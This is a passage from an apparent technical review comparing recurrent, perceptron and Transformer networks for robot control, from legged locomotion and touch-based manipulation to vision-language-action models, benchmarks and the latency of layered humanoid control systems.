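| MiniGrid-Memory, a maze | 1,445 | At most 51 steps | At most 51 steps |
| Secret order of floor pads | 500 | Long | Short |
| Key-to-Door | 530 | Short | Whole episode |
| Active T-Maze | 500 | Whole episode | Whole episode |

In one task, the agent must repeat the first card it saw for 831 steps. This needs only two steps of memory, probably because the agent can copy its own last answer. MuJoCo and most Atari games also need hardly any memory. Almost all tests of network size use MuJoCo or these Atari games, while the tests of memory use small games and mazes. Few tests combine detailed images, long delays and a large network, as a household robot might have to.

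All of these experiments run in simulators, where experience can be collected quickly. A robot that chose ten actions a second would need about 28 hours to collect the million steps that SimbaV2 used for each task, and about 32 years to collect the 10 billion steps of the DMLab-30 test.

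## Moving a body: architecture tests in motor control

Engineers who train walking robots avoid this wait by running thousands of simulated copies at once, then moving the finished policy to the real machine. Many times a second, the policy reads the joint angles, the joint speeds, the tilt of the body and a command such as a walking speed. It usually outputs a target angle for every joint, and a simple controller turns each target into a torque:

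τ = K_p·(q_target − q) − K_d·q̇

q is the joint's current angle and q̇ is its speed. K_p works like the stiffness of a spring that pulls the joint towards its target, and K_d damps the movement. For a small simulated quadruped, Weddington, Ölveczky and Baccus (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning on Cost-Constrained Quadrupedal Hardware*, set K_p to 70 and K_d to 1.2. A joint that is 0.05 radians short of its target and moving towards it at 1 radian a second then gets a torque of 3.5 − 1.2 = 2.3 newton-metres.

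A simulator never matches the real robot exactly, so developers vary friction, masses, sensor noise and delays from one simulated copy to the next. The policy can't observe most of these directly and may have to infer them from how the body has responded over the last few moments, which is one reason to give it a memory.

### Attention between joints

Each token in a Transformer policy can represent a moment in time, as in GTrXL, or a part of the body at a single moment. In the second case, the policy can use information from an ankle to control a hip.

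In *Scalable and General Whole-Body Control for Cross-Humanoid Locomotion*, Xue, Lin and colleagues (2026) used attention in the second way to train one controller for humanoid robots with 12 to 32 movable joints. They generated the training bodies from one template robot by changing its masses, limb proportions and hip joints and locking some of its other joints. Each of the 32 possible joints has its own slot, which holds zeros if a robot lacks that joint. The Transformer turns each slot into a token containing the joint's recent angles, speeds and commands.

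In the first attention layer, each joint can use information only from itself and the joints directly connected to it. A mask blocks the other joints, as a causal mask blocks later words in a text. The left knee, for example, can't use information from the right shoulder until the next layer, which has no mask. With 32 tokens, each attention head makes 1,024 comparisons per layer, however long the robot walks.

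Xue and colleagues compared this design with a multilayer perceptron and with a graph network, in which each layer passes information only between neighbouring joints. The Transformer and the graph network both learned faster and earned more reward than the perceptron. Xue and colleagues argue that the perceptron receives the body as one flat list of numbers, which hides how the joints connect. If so, the benefit came from building the skeleton into the network, which the graph network does without attention. They used the Transformer in their other experiments but didn't claim that it beat the graph network. They support the comparison with training curves but don't report parameter counts or the number of runs.

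The finished controller kept all 12 test robots upright in simulation and earned about 85 per cent as much reward as controllers trained for one robot each. After further training on each robot, it earned about 10 per cent more reward than those single-robot controllers. It also ran on seven real humanoids, where its error in following a commanded speed was 27 to 108 per cent larger than in simulation.

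The bodies used for training mattered at least as much as the network. When Xue and colleagues trained the same Transformer on bodies from a cruder method that treats each body part as a box, it worked on only a few of the test robots. MetaMorph, an earlier Transformer controller, also generalised worse, even though it was trained on the better bodies.

*PolyMorph* (Oh, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) combines recurrence with attention. A GRU summarises the robot's recent movement, and a Transformer with a skeleton mask relates the joints to one another. The policy has only 0.33 million parameters, and it controlled two real quadrupeds walking on four, three and two legs. The reward divides penalties on joint movement by the number of joints, so that a robot with more joints doesn't collect larger penalties. Without this and similar corrections for the number of legs, the average score fell from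 5.0 to 1.1, which suggests that such details can easily matter more than a difference between architectures.

A Transformer can also infer the dynamics of the system it controls. In a linear system, the next state is a weighted sum of the current state and the action, and an engineer who knows the weights can calculate the best controller exactly. *Generalizable Optimal Control with Transformers* (Bin Mohaya, AL-Sunni and colleagues, 2026) trained one Transformer to imitate such controllers for systems of different sizes. The model receives the last few states and the penalties for errors and effort, but not the weights. Its total penalty was typically 0.022 per cent above the minimum on the systems in its training set, and 0.19 per cent above it on new systems after brief further training. The Transformer was compared with the exact solution but not with another network, so a recurrent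 network might have done as well. All 28 systems were simulated, and real robots are not linear.

### Copying movements with one body

When a network controls only one body, the connections between joints are fixed, and a perceptron can learn them during training. *VolMusCo* (Ding, Feng and colleagues, 2026) trained a simulated human body driven by 284 muscles to copy recorded movements. It compared a perceptron with 8.4 million parameters and a Transformer with 7.6 million, each trained for 7,000 rounds on the same two recordings.

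| Measure | Perceptron | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Position error, turning while walking (mm) | 51.6 | 54.4 |
| Position error, juggling (mm) | 10.6 | 18.0 |
| Reward, as a share of the maximum | 0.911 | 0.901 |
| Training time (hours) | 3.2 | 3.5 |

The perceptron's overall error was 14 per cent lower than the Transformer's, and most of the difference came from juggling. Both networks completed both movements. The policy's input was the current state, the previous command, the current frame of the movement and four future frames. It contained no earlier states, so the Transformer had no history to use.

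This is a small experiment. Ding and colleagues report it in an appendix, apparently with one run per network, and they tested both networks on the recordings used for training. A Transformer may also need more than two recordings to show an advantage; Ding and colleagues trained their full system on 60. They describe NVIDIA's SONIC, a motion tracker for humanoids, as scaling up network size, motion data and computation. When all three grow, it is hard to tell how much the network contributed, and a larger network is not necessarily a Transformer.

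Designers can also build much more knowledge of the body into a network than a skeleton mask provides. In *Neural Circuit Architectural Priors for Rat Locomotion*, Bhattasali, Cui and colleagues (2026) based a controller for a simulated rat on the known circuits of the mammalian spinal cord. Fixed weights in part of the network coordinate the four legs and make each one alternate between bending and straightening. Training adjusts only the parts that process sensor feedback and produce the movement commands.

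The rat learned to walk, trot and bound without recordings to copy. Its controller earned at least as much reward as perceptrons, which produced unnatural postures. But an earlier spinal-cord network, built for a simpler quadruped, did far worse on the rat, so a strong inductive bias has to fit the body closely. The same circuit did best when it controlled opposing pairs of simulated muscles and worst when it set torques directly.

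### Delays and missing sensors

Recurrent networks did best when the sensors gave incomplete information. Weddington and colleagues worked with a $300 quadruped whose motors report only their position and take 76 milliseconds to respond, compared with less than 5 milliseconds for more expensive research robots. With a long delay, the current reading doesn't show which earlier commands have yet to take effect.

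Researchers trained a perceptron, an LSTM, a GRU and a Transformer in simulation with the same rewards and training settings. Only the LSTM learned a stable gait without a curriculum. The perceptron learned one with a curriculum that gradually increased the delay and the penalties. The GRU and the Transformer failed either way.

The LSTM had learned to produce a walking rhythm from its own internal state, much as spinal circuits can keep a rhythm going without feedback from the limbs. When the researchers delayed the joint readings by a further 320 milliseconds, the LSTM's leg movements stayed large, while the perceptron's shrank to about a third of that size. On the real robot, the researchers had to adjust one main setting by hand for the LSTM policy and six or more for the perceptron.

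Weddington and colleagues explain the LSTM's success by its memory cell, which can carry an old command forward unchanged. They think that a GRU can't do this reliably because it transforms its state at every step, and that a Transformer has to learn which past steps matter. This explanation isn't fully convincing. The simulated delay was 66 to 86 milliseconds and the policy acted every 20 milliseconds, so it needed to remember only about four commands, which is very few for a GRU.

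The perceptron received only the latest command. Weddington and colleagues note that adding all the commands still in transit restores the Markov property when the delay is fixed and the state is otherwise visible, but they didn't test a perceptron with that input. The Transformer also seems to have trained for only about 5,500 rounds, compared with 15,000 to 20,000 for the LSTM. Since standard Transformers often train badly online without changes such as GTrXL's gates, the Transformer's failure may have more to do with its training than with attention.

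Recurrence worked less well in another part of the same robot's control system. To replace the unreliable joint readings, the team trained a second, smaller network to predict how each motor would respond, using only 390 samples per joint. An LSTM predicted the next step better than a perceptron, but it drifted when each network had to continue from its own predictions. Its average error was then 0.070 radians, compared with 0.028 for the perceptron. The final system therefore used an LSTM to choose movements and perceptrons to predict the motors' responses.

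Transformers have done better with more computing power. Weddington and colleagues cite a 2024 study of humanoid walking by Radosavovic and colleagues, in which a Transformer performed about 7 per cent better than an LSTM. That project used four data-centre GPUs and first trained a teacher policy with access to the simulator's full state, from which the final controller learned. Weddington and colleagues used a single consumer GPU and no teacher. They consider the 7 per cent gain too small to justify using a Transformer on cheap hardware.

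Touch is another case where one reading isn't enough. Pan, Coros and colleagues (*Beyond Binary*, 2026) trained a robot hand with 16 joints to insert a peg into a hole and to balance a ball on a plate. Without cameras, the controller has to infer from fingertip readings how the peg is touching the hole or where the ball is rolling. They compared a GRU with perceptrons that received the last 3, 5, 10 or 20 observations.

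The GRU learned faster and reached a better result on both tasks, and the perceptrons gained less and less from longer histories. One possible reason is input size. The joint angles and previous commands alone take up 32 numbers per step, so a perceptron with a 20-step history reads 640 of them at once, while the GRU reads 32 and carries earlier information in its state. Pan and colleagues also suggest that the recurrent state smooths out sensor noise. They ran each network five times with identical training settings, which makes this one of the more careful comparisons, although settings that suit a GRU may not suit a perceptron. They did not test a Transformer. Their GRU learned with touch readings that arrived 50 to 100 milliseconds late, which is further reason to think GRUs can handle such delays.

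### Learning how a soft arm moves

Some robots are too hard to simulate with standard software, so developers train a model of the robot on recordings. Kaundinya, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerated Reinforcement Learning for Soft Robotics*, did this for a 30-centimetre silicone arm that moves by air pressure. They trained the policy on this model in three hours, and estimate that the same training on the arm itself would have taken three years.

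The researchers built three models of the arm, each from about two hours of recordings, and trained a policy on each model, keeping everything else the same. One model was a set of polynomial equations that describe the arm with only six numbers, which works because the arm's vibrations die out quickly compared with changes in the commands. The other two were a recurrent network and a Transformer, which each read the last 32 steps.

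| Learned model of the arm | Parameters | Time to train the model |
|---|---|---|
| Polynomial equations | 6,924 | 5 minutes |
| Recurrent network | 4.8 million | 13 hours |
| Transformer | 1.7 million | 100 hours |

On the real arm, the policy trained on the polynomial model followed its targets with 40 per cent less error than the better of the other two, and the policy trained on the Transformer model did worst. This experiment tested attention as a simulator, not as the network that chooses the actions. The comparison also favoured the polynomial, because the arm's motion depended little on its past, leaving little for a 32-step window to capture, and two hours is very little data for a network with millions of parameters.

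### What separates the cases

The table puts the comparisons side by side. A dash means that no parameter count is available.

| Study and body | Networks | Parameters | Training | Result | On hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xue and colleagues, many humanoids | Perceptron, graph network, Transformer | — | Simulation with varied bodies | Graph network and Transformer beat perceptron | Transformer, on seven robots |
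| Ding and colleagues, muscle-driven human | Perceptron, Transformer | 8.4 and 7.6 million | Two recordings, two GPUs | Perceptron's error 14% lower | No |
| Weddington and colleagues, cheap quadruped | Perceptron, LSTM, GRU, Transformer | — | Simulation, one GPU | Only the LSTM learned without a curriculum | LSTM and perceptron |
| Pan and colleagues, robot hand | GRU, perceptrons with stacked history | — | Simulation, five runs each | GRU best on both tasks | GRU |
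| Bhattasali and colleagues, rat | Spinal-circuit network, perceptrons | — | Simulation, rewards only | Similar or higher reward, more natural gaits | No |
| Kaundinya and colleagues, soft arm | Polynomial, recurrent and Transformer models of the arm | 6,924; 4.8 million; 1.7 million | Two hours of recordings | Policy from the polynomial model had 40% less error | Yes |

The Transformer's clearest success in motor control came when one controller had to work for many bodies. Giving each joint its own token suits that problem because the same layers can process any set of joints. But a graph network has the same advantage, and a robot maker with a single product doesn't need it.

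When the body is fixed and the policy sees most of what it needs, a perceptron is enough. When delays or reliance on touch hide part of the state, memory helps, and the recurrent networks in these tests provided it with little computation. A robot often needs only a few steps of history, far fewer than in the maze tests where attention's exact record of the past beat an LSTM. The cases also differ widely in data and computing power. The Transformer did better than an LSTM in the project with four large GPUs and a teacher policy, and it failed in the one with a single GPU and a short training run.

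These patterns rest on a handful of studies, and only the one on the low-cost quadruped had comparing architectures as its main purpose. Most teams tested alternatives to choose a network for a larger system, and they generally gave each network the same settings instead of tuning each one separately. A fairer test would use one robot with a known delay to compare a perceptron that sees its last several commands, a GRU, an LSTM and a gated Transformer, with equal tuning and several runs each. Oh and colleagues avoid choosing between recurrence and attention by using a recurrent network for time and attention for the body.

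## Robot policies built on pretrained Transformers

The controllers in those tests follow a target speed or copy a recorded movement. A robot asked to put a cup on a coaster must also recognise the cup and understand the request. Many developers of such robots now take a Transformer pretrained on images and text and train it further on recordings of robots at work. They seem to be converging on the Transformer, but their results could owe more to the pretraining or the robot recordings than to attention.

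### From camera images to movements

*π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical recent vision-language-action model from the robotics company Physical Intelligence. The model has about five billion parameters, of which four billion belong to Google's Gemma 3, a vision-language model whose image encoder turns pictures from up to four cameras into tokens. The written instruction and the robot's joint positions also become tokens. A separate Transformer with 860 million parameters, the action expert, attends to Gemma 3's internal vectors and produces the robot's movements.

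Google's RT-2 and the open model OpenVLA treat movements as text and have no separate action network. They divide the range of each motor command into small intervals, usually 256, and assign each interval a token. With a range of −1 to 1, a command of 0.30 falls into an interval with midpoint 0.301. The models write one token per command, so an arm that needs seven commands at each step needs seven tokens.

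The alternative is to predict the numbers themselves. If half of the demonstrators moved the arm left around a bowl and half moved it right, a network that minimises the squared error will steer straight into the bowl. Diffusion and flow matching avoid this by turning random numbers, step by step, into one plausible movement. In flow matching, training takes a recorded movement a and random noise ε, and picks a point on the straight line between them:

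x_τ = (1 − τ)·ε + τ·a, with τ between 0 and 1

From x_τ, τ and the backbone's vectors, the network learns to predict the direction a − ε. If ε is −0.4 and a is 0.6, the correct prediction is 1.0 everywhere on that line. To choose an action, the program starts from fresh noise and follows the predicted direction in a few steps (π0.7 takes five). Different starting noise can lead to the left-hand or the right-hand route, but rarely to the average of the two.

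### Action chunks

An action chunk is a short series of future actions that a model predicts at once. π0.7 predicts 50 actions per chunk, which cover one second on most of Physical Intelligence's robots. The robot carries out 15 or 25 of them before switching to a newer chunk, so the large model has to run only two or three times a second. Chunks also make the robot less likely to waver between a left-hand and a right-hand route.

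Generating a chunk of actions as plain tokens is slow, because two arms with 14 commands per step would need 700 tokens for 50 steps. FAST compresses the chunk into fewer tokens. During π0.7's training, the backbone learns to predict FAST tokens and the action expert learns flow matching. Ai and colleagues stop the action expert's error signal from reaching the backbone, so the backbone learns only from the more stable token predictions.

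*StarVLA-α* (Ye, Gao and colleagues, 2026) compares four kinds of output, each attached to the same pretrained model, Alibaba's four-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL. The table gives their success rates in simulation, in per cent. The LIBERO and WidowX tests use one arm, RoboTwin uses two, and RoboCasa uses a humanoid at a table.

| Output | LIBERO | WidowX | RoboTwin | RoboCasa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
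| FAST tokens | 97.8 | 35.6 | 83.2 | 45.0 |
| Numbers from a small perceptron | 98.8 | 64.6 | 88.3 | 53.8 |
| Flow matching, as in NVIDIA's GR00T | 98.7 | 65.3 | 88.5 | 52.8 |
| Flow matching, as in Physical Intelligence's π0 | 98.1 | 65.9 | 88.8 | 48.9 |

The perceptron did about as well as flow matching, so the left-or-right problem seems to matter little in these tasks. Tokens did worst. But in blind trials on real robots, *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) found that policies with compressed tokens beat versions with flow matching. The action network's error signal may damage what the backbone has learned about language, which would hurt most when people write their own instructions. Ye and colleagues trained the backbone at a tenth of the output network's learning rate, which may have limited this damage.

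### Trials on real robots

Google's RT-1, from 2022, passed images through a convolutional network and then a fairly small Transformer. After training on about 130,000 demonstrations, it succeeded on 97 per cent of the instructions it had practised and 76 per cent of new ones. RT-2, from 2023, was built on vision-language models pretrained on web data. In about 6,000 trials, it did roughly as well as RT-1 on familiar tasks and raised the success rate in unfamiliar situations from 32 to 62 per cent. OpenVLA, from 2024, reported a success rate 16.5 percentage points higher across 29 tasks than that of RT-2-X, a version of RT-2 trained on data from many kinds of robot.

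In all three cases the developers tested their own model. Ye and colleagues list scores for the same models on SimplerEnv, a simulation of Google's robot, where RT-1 scored 52.4, RT-2-X 46.3 and OpenVLA 34.3. When the scenes varied more in appearance, RT-1 fell to 43.7 and RT-2-X rose to 54.4, which supports Google's finding that web pretraining helps most in unfamiliar settings.

The newer models attempt much harder work. π0.7 made espresso, folded laundry and peeled vegetables without extra training for each task. Its success rate was often above 90 per cent on tasks in its training data, and 60 to 80 per cent on new tasks or new combinations of task and robot. In one test, it folded shirts with a pair of heavy industrial arms, although its training recordings of folding came from other, mostly smaller robots. It succeeded 80 per cent of the time, about the same as the 80.6 per cent managed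 by ten expert human operators who had also never folded a shirt with those arms. These are again the developer's own tests, and Ai and colleagues concede that they can't be sure which tasks are truly new, because such a large dataset may contain related skills. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics (2025) more than doubled its rivals' performance on a generalisation test that the company designed itself.

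Success rates were lower on RoboChallenge, a public benchmark whose organisers host the robots. Ye and colleagues report results for 11 tabletop tasks on one type of arm, apparently with ten attempts per task. Five of the tasks are shown here.

| Task (success rate, %) | StarVLA-α | π0.5 | π0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put cup on coaster | 100 | 70 | 0 |
| Open the drawer | 20 | 50 | 0 |
| Place shoes on rack | 50 | 0 | 0 |
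| Turn on light switch | 50 | 10 | 20 |
| Fold dishcloth | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average of all 11 tasks | 33.6 | 12.7 | 3.6 |

π0 and π0.5 are earlier models from Physical Intelligence, which might have got more out of them by tuning them itself. Even so, the best model failed two times in three.

### Pretrained against untrained backbones

Ye and colleagues also changed the backbone's starting weights while keeping the output network and training procedure the same. They ran all the tests in simulation.

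| Starting weights | LIBERO | WidowX | RoboCasa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 77.5 | 24.8 | 28.8 |
| Florence-2 | 93.2 | 53.4 | 39.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 95.5 | 65.6 | 53.6 |
| Qwen3-VL | 97.8 | 70.2 | 57.3 |
| Qwen3.5 | 98.2 | 71.3 | 56.1 |

A Transformer trained from random weights had less than half the success rate of the best pretrained ones on WidowX and about half on RoboCasa, so attention alone can't explain why these models succeed. Google had seen the same effect on real robots, where a five-billion-parameter version of RT-2 did very poorly without web pretraining.

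The pretraining doesn't have to involve language. *Vision-Language-Action or World-Action?* (2026) tested a policy built on a video model. The policy succeeded on LIBERO about 97.5 per cent of the time with a pretrained visual backbone, and 71 or 84 per cent with a random one, depending on an additional training target. In *Kimodo-Policy* (2026), the backbone of a humanoid's policy had learned to generate body movements. The robot succeeded 18 per cent of the time with random weights, 32 per cent when the researchers let the pretrained weights change during further training, and 52 per cent when they froze them. Like the blocked error signal in π0.7, this result suggests that careless further training can destroy much of what pretraining provides.

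Training settings can matter almost as much as pretraining. Ye and colleagues raised the success rate on the WidowX robot from 35 to 70 per cent by increasing the batch size from 64 to 1,024. Doubling the backbone from two to four billion parameters added 18 percentage points, but doubling it again added only about one. Differences in performance between two published robot models may therefore reflect their batch sizes more than their designs.

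### What robot recordings add

Robot recordings help a policy when they resemble its task. Ye and colleagues gave their model extra training on one of three robot datasets before training it on the tasks themselves. RoboTwin's two-armed tasks had only 50 demonstrations each, and RoboCasa's humanoid tasks had 1,000 each.

| Extra robot training | Recordings | RoboTwin | RoboCasa |
|---|---|---|---|
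| None | 0 | 50.3 | 53.8 |
| Open X-Embodiment, many robots | 232,600 | 30.2 | 27.8 |
| InternData-A1, partly the same robots as RoboTwin | 630,000 | 63.6 | 35.4 |
| Varied recordings from RoboTwin itself | 25,000 | 79.7 | 33.3 |

The smallest dataset improved performance on RoboTwin most because it matched the tasks, but every dataset reduced performance on the humanoid. The benefit also shrank with more demonstrations. With 500 additional varied demonstrations per task, the model scored 88.2 on RoboTwin without extra training and at most 88.8 with it. *VLA Adaptation with Real and Simulated Data* (2026) reports a similar result on a chess-playing robot with 10,000 demonstrations, where π0.5 reached 60 per cent with or without its earlier robot training. The researchers didn't repeat the comparison with fewer demonstrations, where earlier training might have helped.

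Robot data helped more in other tests. In *OpenWAM* (2026), a policy that started from a general video model succeeded 68.4 per cent of the time, compared with 97.8 per cent for one whose video model had also trained on robot videos. In *AVA-VLA* (2025), a standard policy scored 94.5 per cent on long LIBERO tasks when its backbone had already trained on robot data, compared with 90.0 and 89.4 per cent for two backbones that hadn't. Size made almost no difference between those two, though one had seven billion parameters and the other half a billion.

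The variety and labelling of the training data also matter. Ai and colleagues attached notes on speed, quality and mistakes to each recording, then asked for high speed, top quality and no mistakes when the robot acted, much as the Decision Transformer uses its return label. They trained eight models to fold laundry, using the best 30, 50 or 80 per cent of the recordings or all of them, with and without the notes. Adding poorer recordings kept improving performance when the models had the notes, but could reduce it when they did not. Removing the most varied fifth of the robot data hurt performance on new tasks much more than removing a random fifth.

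### Whether the backbone needs attention

Nearly all of these experiments keep the Transformer and change something else, so they can't measure what attention contributes. The closest comparison is in the table of starting weights. Qwen3.5, a model with three-quarters recurrent layers, did as well as Qwen3-VL, which uses attention throughout. The two models' pretraining also differs, so this isn't a controlled test of attention, but it suggests that a robot policy can benefit from web pretraining even when its backbone is mostly recurrent. Until developers recently pretrained such networks, a team that wanted a strong pretrained backbone had little choice but to use a Transformer.

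Smaller policies without a language model allow a more direct comparison between Transformers and other networks. In 2023, Cheng Chi and colleagues introduced Diffusion Policy, which generates chunks of actions by diffusion, in a convolutional version and a Transformer version. The Transformer did better when actions had to change quickly, but it was harder to tune, so they advised people to try the convolutional version first. In 2024, Xiaogang Jia and colleagues compared Mamba with Transformers for imitation learning. On LIBERO, Mamba did better when demonstrations were scarce, and the two performed similarly on the full dataset.

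*Generalizable Geometric Prior and Recurrent Spiking Feature Learning for Humanoid Robot Manipulation* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that its recurrent policy performed 19 per cent better than Diffusion Policy and learned from a fifth of the data. The system also uses a vision-language model to choose among skills and receives information about the shapes of objects, so the gains may not come from recurrence.

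These policies also make little use of attention's ability to retrieve exact details from the past. StarVLA-α receives only the current images, and adding the previous two frames slightly lowered its scores on all three benchmarks Ye and colleagues tried. π0.7 takes up to six frames per camera, spaced one second apart, but its encoder compresses them into the same number of tokens as a single frame. Attention in these policies mainly connects words with parts of the image, as it learned to do in pretraining.

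### The case against, and the independent tests

The sceptics' first complaint is that these models often ignore instructions. *Grounded Semantic Re-Binding for Robust Instruction Generalization in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes a real robot that faced the same objects in all six tasks, so only the instruction showed which one to do. The model made the same movement whatever the instruction and failed every trial. A modified version succeeded in 50 per cent of trials with the original wording and 40 per cent with a paraphrase. Ai and colleagues explain that if a robot always does the same thing in a given scene during training, the model learns to copy the action and ignore the words. They tested this by asking π0.7 to do the reverse of its training, putting dishes in the trash and trash in the dish bin, and it did much better than their earlier models.

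The second complaint is that even policies with a pretrained backbone need many demonstrations. StarVLA-α succeeded on 9.8 per cent of the humanoid tasks after ten demonstrations per task, 39.4 per cent after 100, and 53.8 per cent after 1,000. An undated blog post by a robotics researcher, *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?*, puts π0.5's training data at tens of thousands of hours of real robot operation and credits this for the model's continued high rankings. That is a few years of continuous operation by one robot, which is little data compared with the text a language model learns from.

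Developers mostly test their own models, often on benchmarks that have become too easy. Every pretrained backbone in Ye and colleagues' test scored above 93 on LIBERO, and even the untrained one reached 77.5.

In RoboArena, evaluators arranged a scene of their own choosing, wrote an instruction, and ran two policies one after the other without knowing which was which. Atreya and colleagues collected 612 of these comparisons across seven policies. They also had the evaluators run the other five policies on every task, for 4,284 trials in all. Judged against this full set of results, the blind comparisons ranked the policies more accurately than a conventional test with 17 fixed tasks and 44 trials per policy. The winning policy had trained on data from many robots before its final training. It beat policies that used the same kind of tokens but started from an ordinary vision-language model,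 which is evidence from real robots that robot data helps. Pertsch, Finn and Levine worked on both RoboArena and π0.7, but the blind design limits how much that could have affected the results.

Even this system was open to abuse. According to the blog post, some teams volunteered as evaluators but often left their assigned evaluations unfinished, and the site now marks models with few trials. The post finds no clear winner across the leaderboards. NVIDIA runs its own leaderboard in simulation and says that the ranking correlates strongly with RoboArena's. On it, π0-FAST, the version of π0 with compressed tokens, succeeded in 23.3 per cent of 420 trials, NVIDIA's GR00T N1.6 in 10.0 per cent, and π0 in 6.4 per cent. On another simulated benchmark, RoboDojo, the leading entry had an average success rate of about 36 per cent at the start of December 2026, according to a report by the Chinese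 news site 环球网, *Manifold AI流形空间登顶RoboDojo主榜 物理AI加速走向产线* (2026).

Low scores on hard benchmarks don't show that the approach is failing. RoboArena's evaluators could take a policy to a new room and give it a new task, and in Ye and colleagues' own tests on a real arm, success fell only from 85 to 76 per cent when they changed the objects, colours or positions. But the models still need to be adapted for each job. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (October 2026) announced a beta version of an online service where users upload their own data to adapt one of the company's latest models to their robots.

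Other designs also remain competitive where the robot has to move around. The blog post's author once ran a contest in which robots had to find an object in a home and carry it somewhere else. About 60 teams entered, and the winner used a pretrained vision model to recognise objects but planned its movements with conventional, model-based methods.

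## The networks inside working decision systems

A humanoid robot has to keep its balance while it interprets a request, and balancing leaves far less time for computation than interpreting does. Developers therefore usually combine several networks that run at different speeds. Cars, chess engines and software agents have different time limits, and their developers have chosen different designs.

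### Layers in a humanoid robot

*Helix*, published by the robotics company Figure in February 2025, gives one of the fuller descriptions of a working system. Two networks control a humanoid's upper body. "System 2" is an open vision-language model with seven billion parameters, which runs 7 to 9 times a second. It condenses the camera image, the robot's state and the instruction into a single vector. "System 1" is a Transformer with 80 million parameters. It combines the latest version of that vector with fresh camera images and sends commands for 35 joints and other movements 200 times a second. A convolutional network, which Figure pretrained entirely in simulation, processes System 1's images first.

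Each network has its own GPU on the robot. The vector from System 2 is always slightly out of date when System 1 uses it, so Figure built the same delay into the training data.

Helix 02, from January 2026, added control of the legs and a third network, System 0. According to Figure's *Introducing Helix 02*, System 1 is still a Transformer and now sets a target for every joint 200 times a second. System 0, which has 10 million parameters, turns those targets into motor commands 1,000 times a second. It learned in simulation to copy more than 1,000 hours of human movement, and it replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written code. Figure doesn't say what type of network System 0 is.

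Google's first *Gemini Robotics* (2025) model, for two-armed robots, splits the work between a large model in a data centre and a small decoder on the robot. *GR00T N1* (2025) pairs a vision-language model with a diffusion Transformer that produces the movements. The research systems *CLIFT* (2026) and *Beyond Decoupled Control* (2026) put a large model on top of a separate controller that keeps a humanoid robot balanced.

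| System | Date | Large model | Layers below it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Figure, Helix | February 2025 | 7 billion parameters, 7 to 9 times a second | Transformer, 200 times a second |
| *Gemini Robotics* | March 2025 | In the cloud, under 160 ms per answer | Decoder on the robot, 50 actions a second |
| Figure, Helix 02 | January 2026 | Rate not published | Transformer, 200 times a second, then System 0, 1,000 times a second |
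| *CLIFT* | July 2026 | One 1.6-second chunk at a time | Controller trained by reinforcement learning |
| *Beyond Decoupled Control* | November 2026 | 10 chunks a second | Whole-body controller, 50 targets a second |

Google's newer models follow the same pattern. Parada's *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (2026) announced a model that can control an entire humanoid, while a separate reasoning model plans the steps. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), this planner is based on Gemini 3.5 Flash and outputs text. For the smaller version that runs on the robot, Google DeepMind recommends separate low-level controllers for balance, force and collision-free movement (*Gemini Robotics On-Device 2*, 2026).

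A few researchers have tried to do without the layers. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes SENTINEL, which turns an instruction and the body's sensor readings directly into joint commands on a real humanoid. But SENTINEL learned from movements that an existing whole-body controller had produced in simulation, and a small extra component, trained by reinforcement learning, corrects its commands.

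### What fits into a millisecond

Jiang, Clemons and colleagues (2026), in *How Fast Can I Run My VLA?*, estimate how long robot models take on different chips. Each operation in a network has to do arithmetic and fetch numbers from memory, and the slower of the two sets the time:

time = max(arithmetic operations / chip speed, bytes / memory bandwidth)

Memory speed is the bottleneck on Jetson Thor, an NVIDIA robot chip that can read 270 gigabytes a second, or 135 million two-byte parameters a millisecond. The table shows how long this chip would take just to read each network's parameters once. The Helix rows are only illustrations, because Figure doesn't name the chips it uses.

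| Network | Parameters | Time to read them once |
|---|---|---|
| Helix 02, System 0 | 10 million | 0.07 ms |
| Helix, System 1 | 80 million | 0.6 ms |
| π0, the whole model | 2.7 billion | 20 ms |
| Helix, System 2 | 7 billion | 52 ms |

A full pass takes longer, which Jiang and colleagues estimate at 53 milliseconds for π0 on Thor. About half of that goes to the action expert, which has to read its parameters again for each of ten flow-matching steps. On the B100, a powerful data-centre chip, the same model takes 3.2 milliseconds, still more than three times the 1 millisecond available to a controller that acts 1,000 times a second. A hypothetical version with 9.1 billion parameters would take about 256 milliseconds on Thor. These estimates are best cases, and a carefully optimised program for π0 reached only 73 to 83 per cent of the predicted speed on another chip.

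The deadline limits the size of the network, but it doesn't rule out attention. A 10-million-parameter Transformer with one token per joint makes few comparisons, so it could meet the deadline too. Attention over a long history takes more memory and time. When Jiang and colleagues gave π0 the images from 1,000 earlier steps, its stored keys and values grew to 13.2 gigabytes and each pass on Thor took 768 milliseconds, compared with 123 milliseconds for 100 earlier steps.

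### What action chunks solve

Chunks let a slow model supply commands at a high rate. The cloud version of *Gemini Robotics* takes about 250 milliseconds to go from camera image to chunk, yet the robot receives 50 actions a second. If each chunk has to last until the next one is ready, it needs at least 13 actions. Longer chunks add little computation time. Jiang and colleagues estimate that increasing π0's chunk from 50 to 250 actions lengthens the total computation on a B100 by only 11 per cent.

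But chunks don't make the robot react sooner. If a cup slips just after the camera takes a picture, the model can't respond until it has processed a later one. A falling cup drops about 31 centimetres in 250 milliseconds. The humanoid in *CLIFT* finishes its 1.6-second chunk before it plans again, so the large model could miss an event for more than 1.6 seconds. *Latency-Tolerant Cloud-Edge Collaborative Vision-Language-Action Models via Emergent Representational Specialization* (2026) makes the same point about cloud models, whose output describes the scene when the picture was taken, not when the robot acts.

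Starting the next computation before the robot has finished the last chunk lets the network run more often, but it doesn't make the robot react faster. Jiang and colleagues estimate that this raises the rate from 3.7 to 50.5 passes a second for a B100 in a distant data centre, reached over 4G. Each answer still arrives 273 milliseconds after the picture it is based on.

The lower layers cover part of this gap. System 0 reads the joints and the motion of the robot's base 1,000 times a second, so it can correct a stumble, but it has no camera to detect the cup. System 1 processes new images, which is a good reason to have a middle layer.

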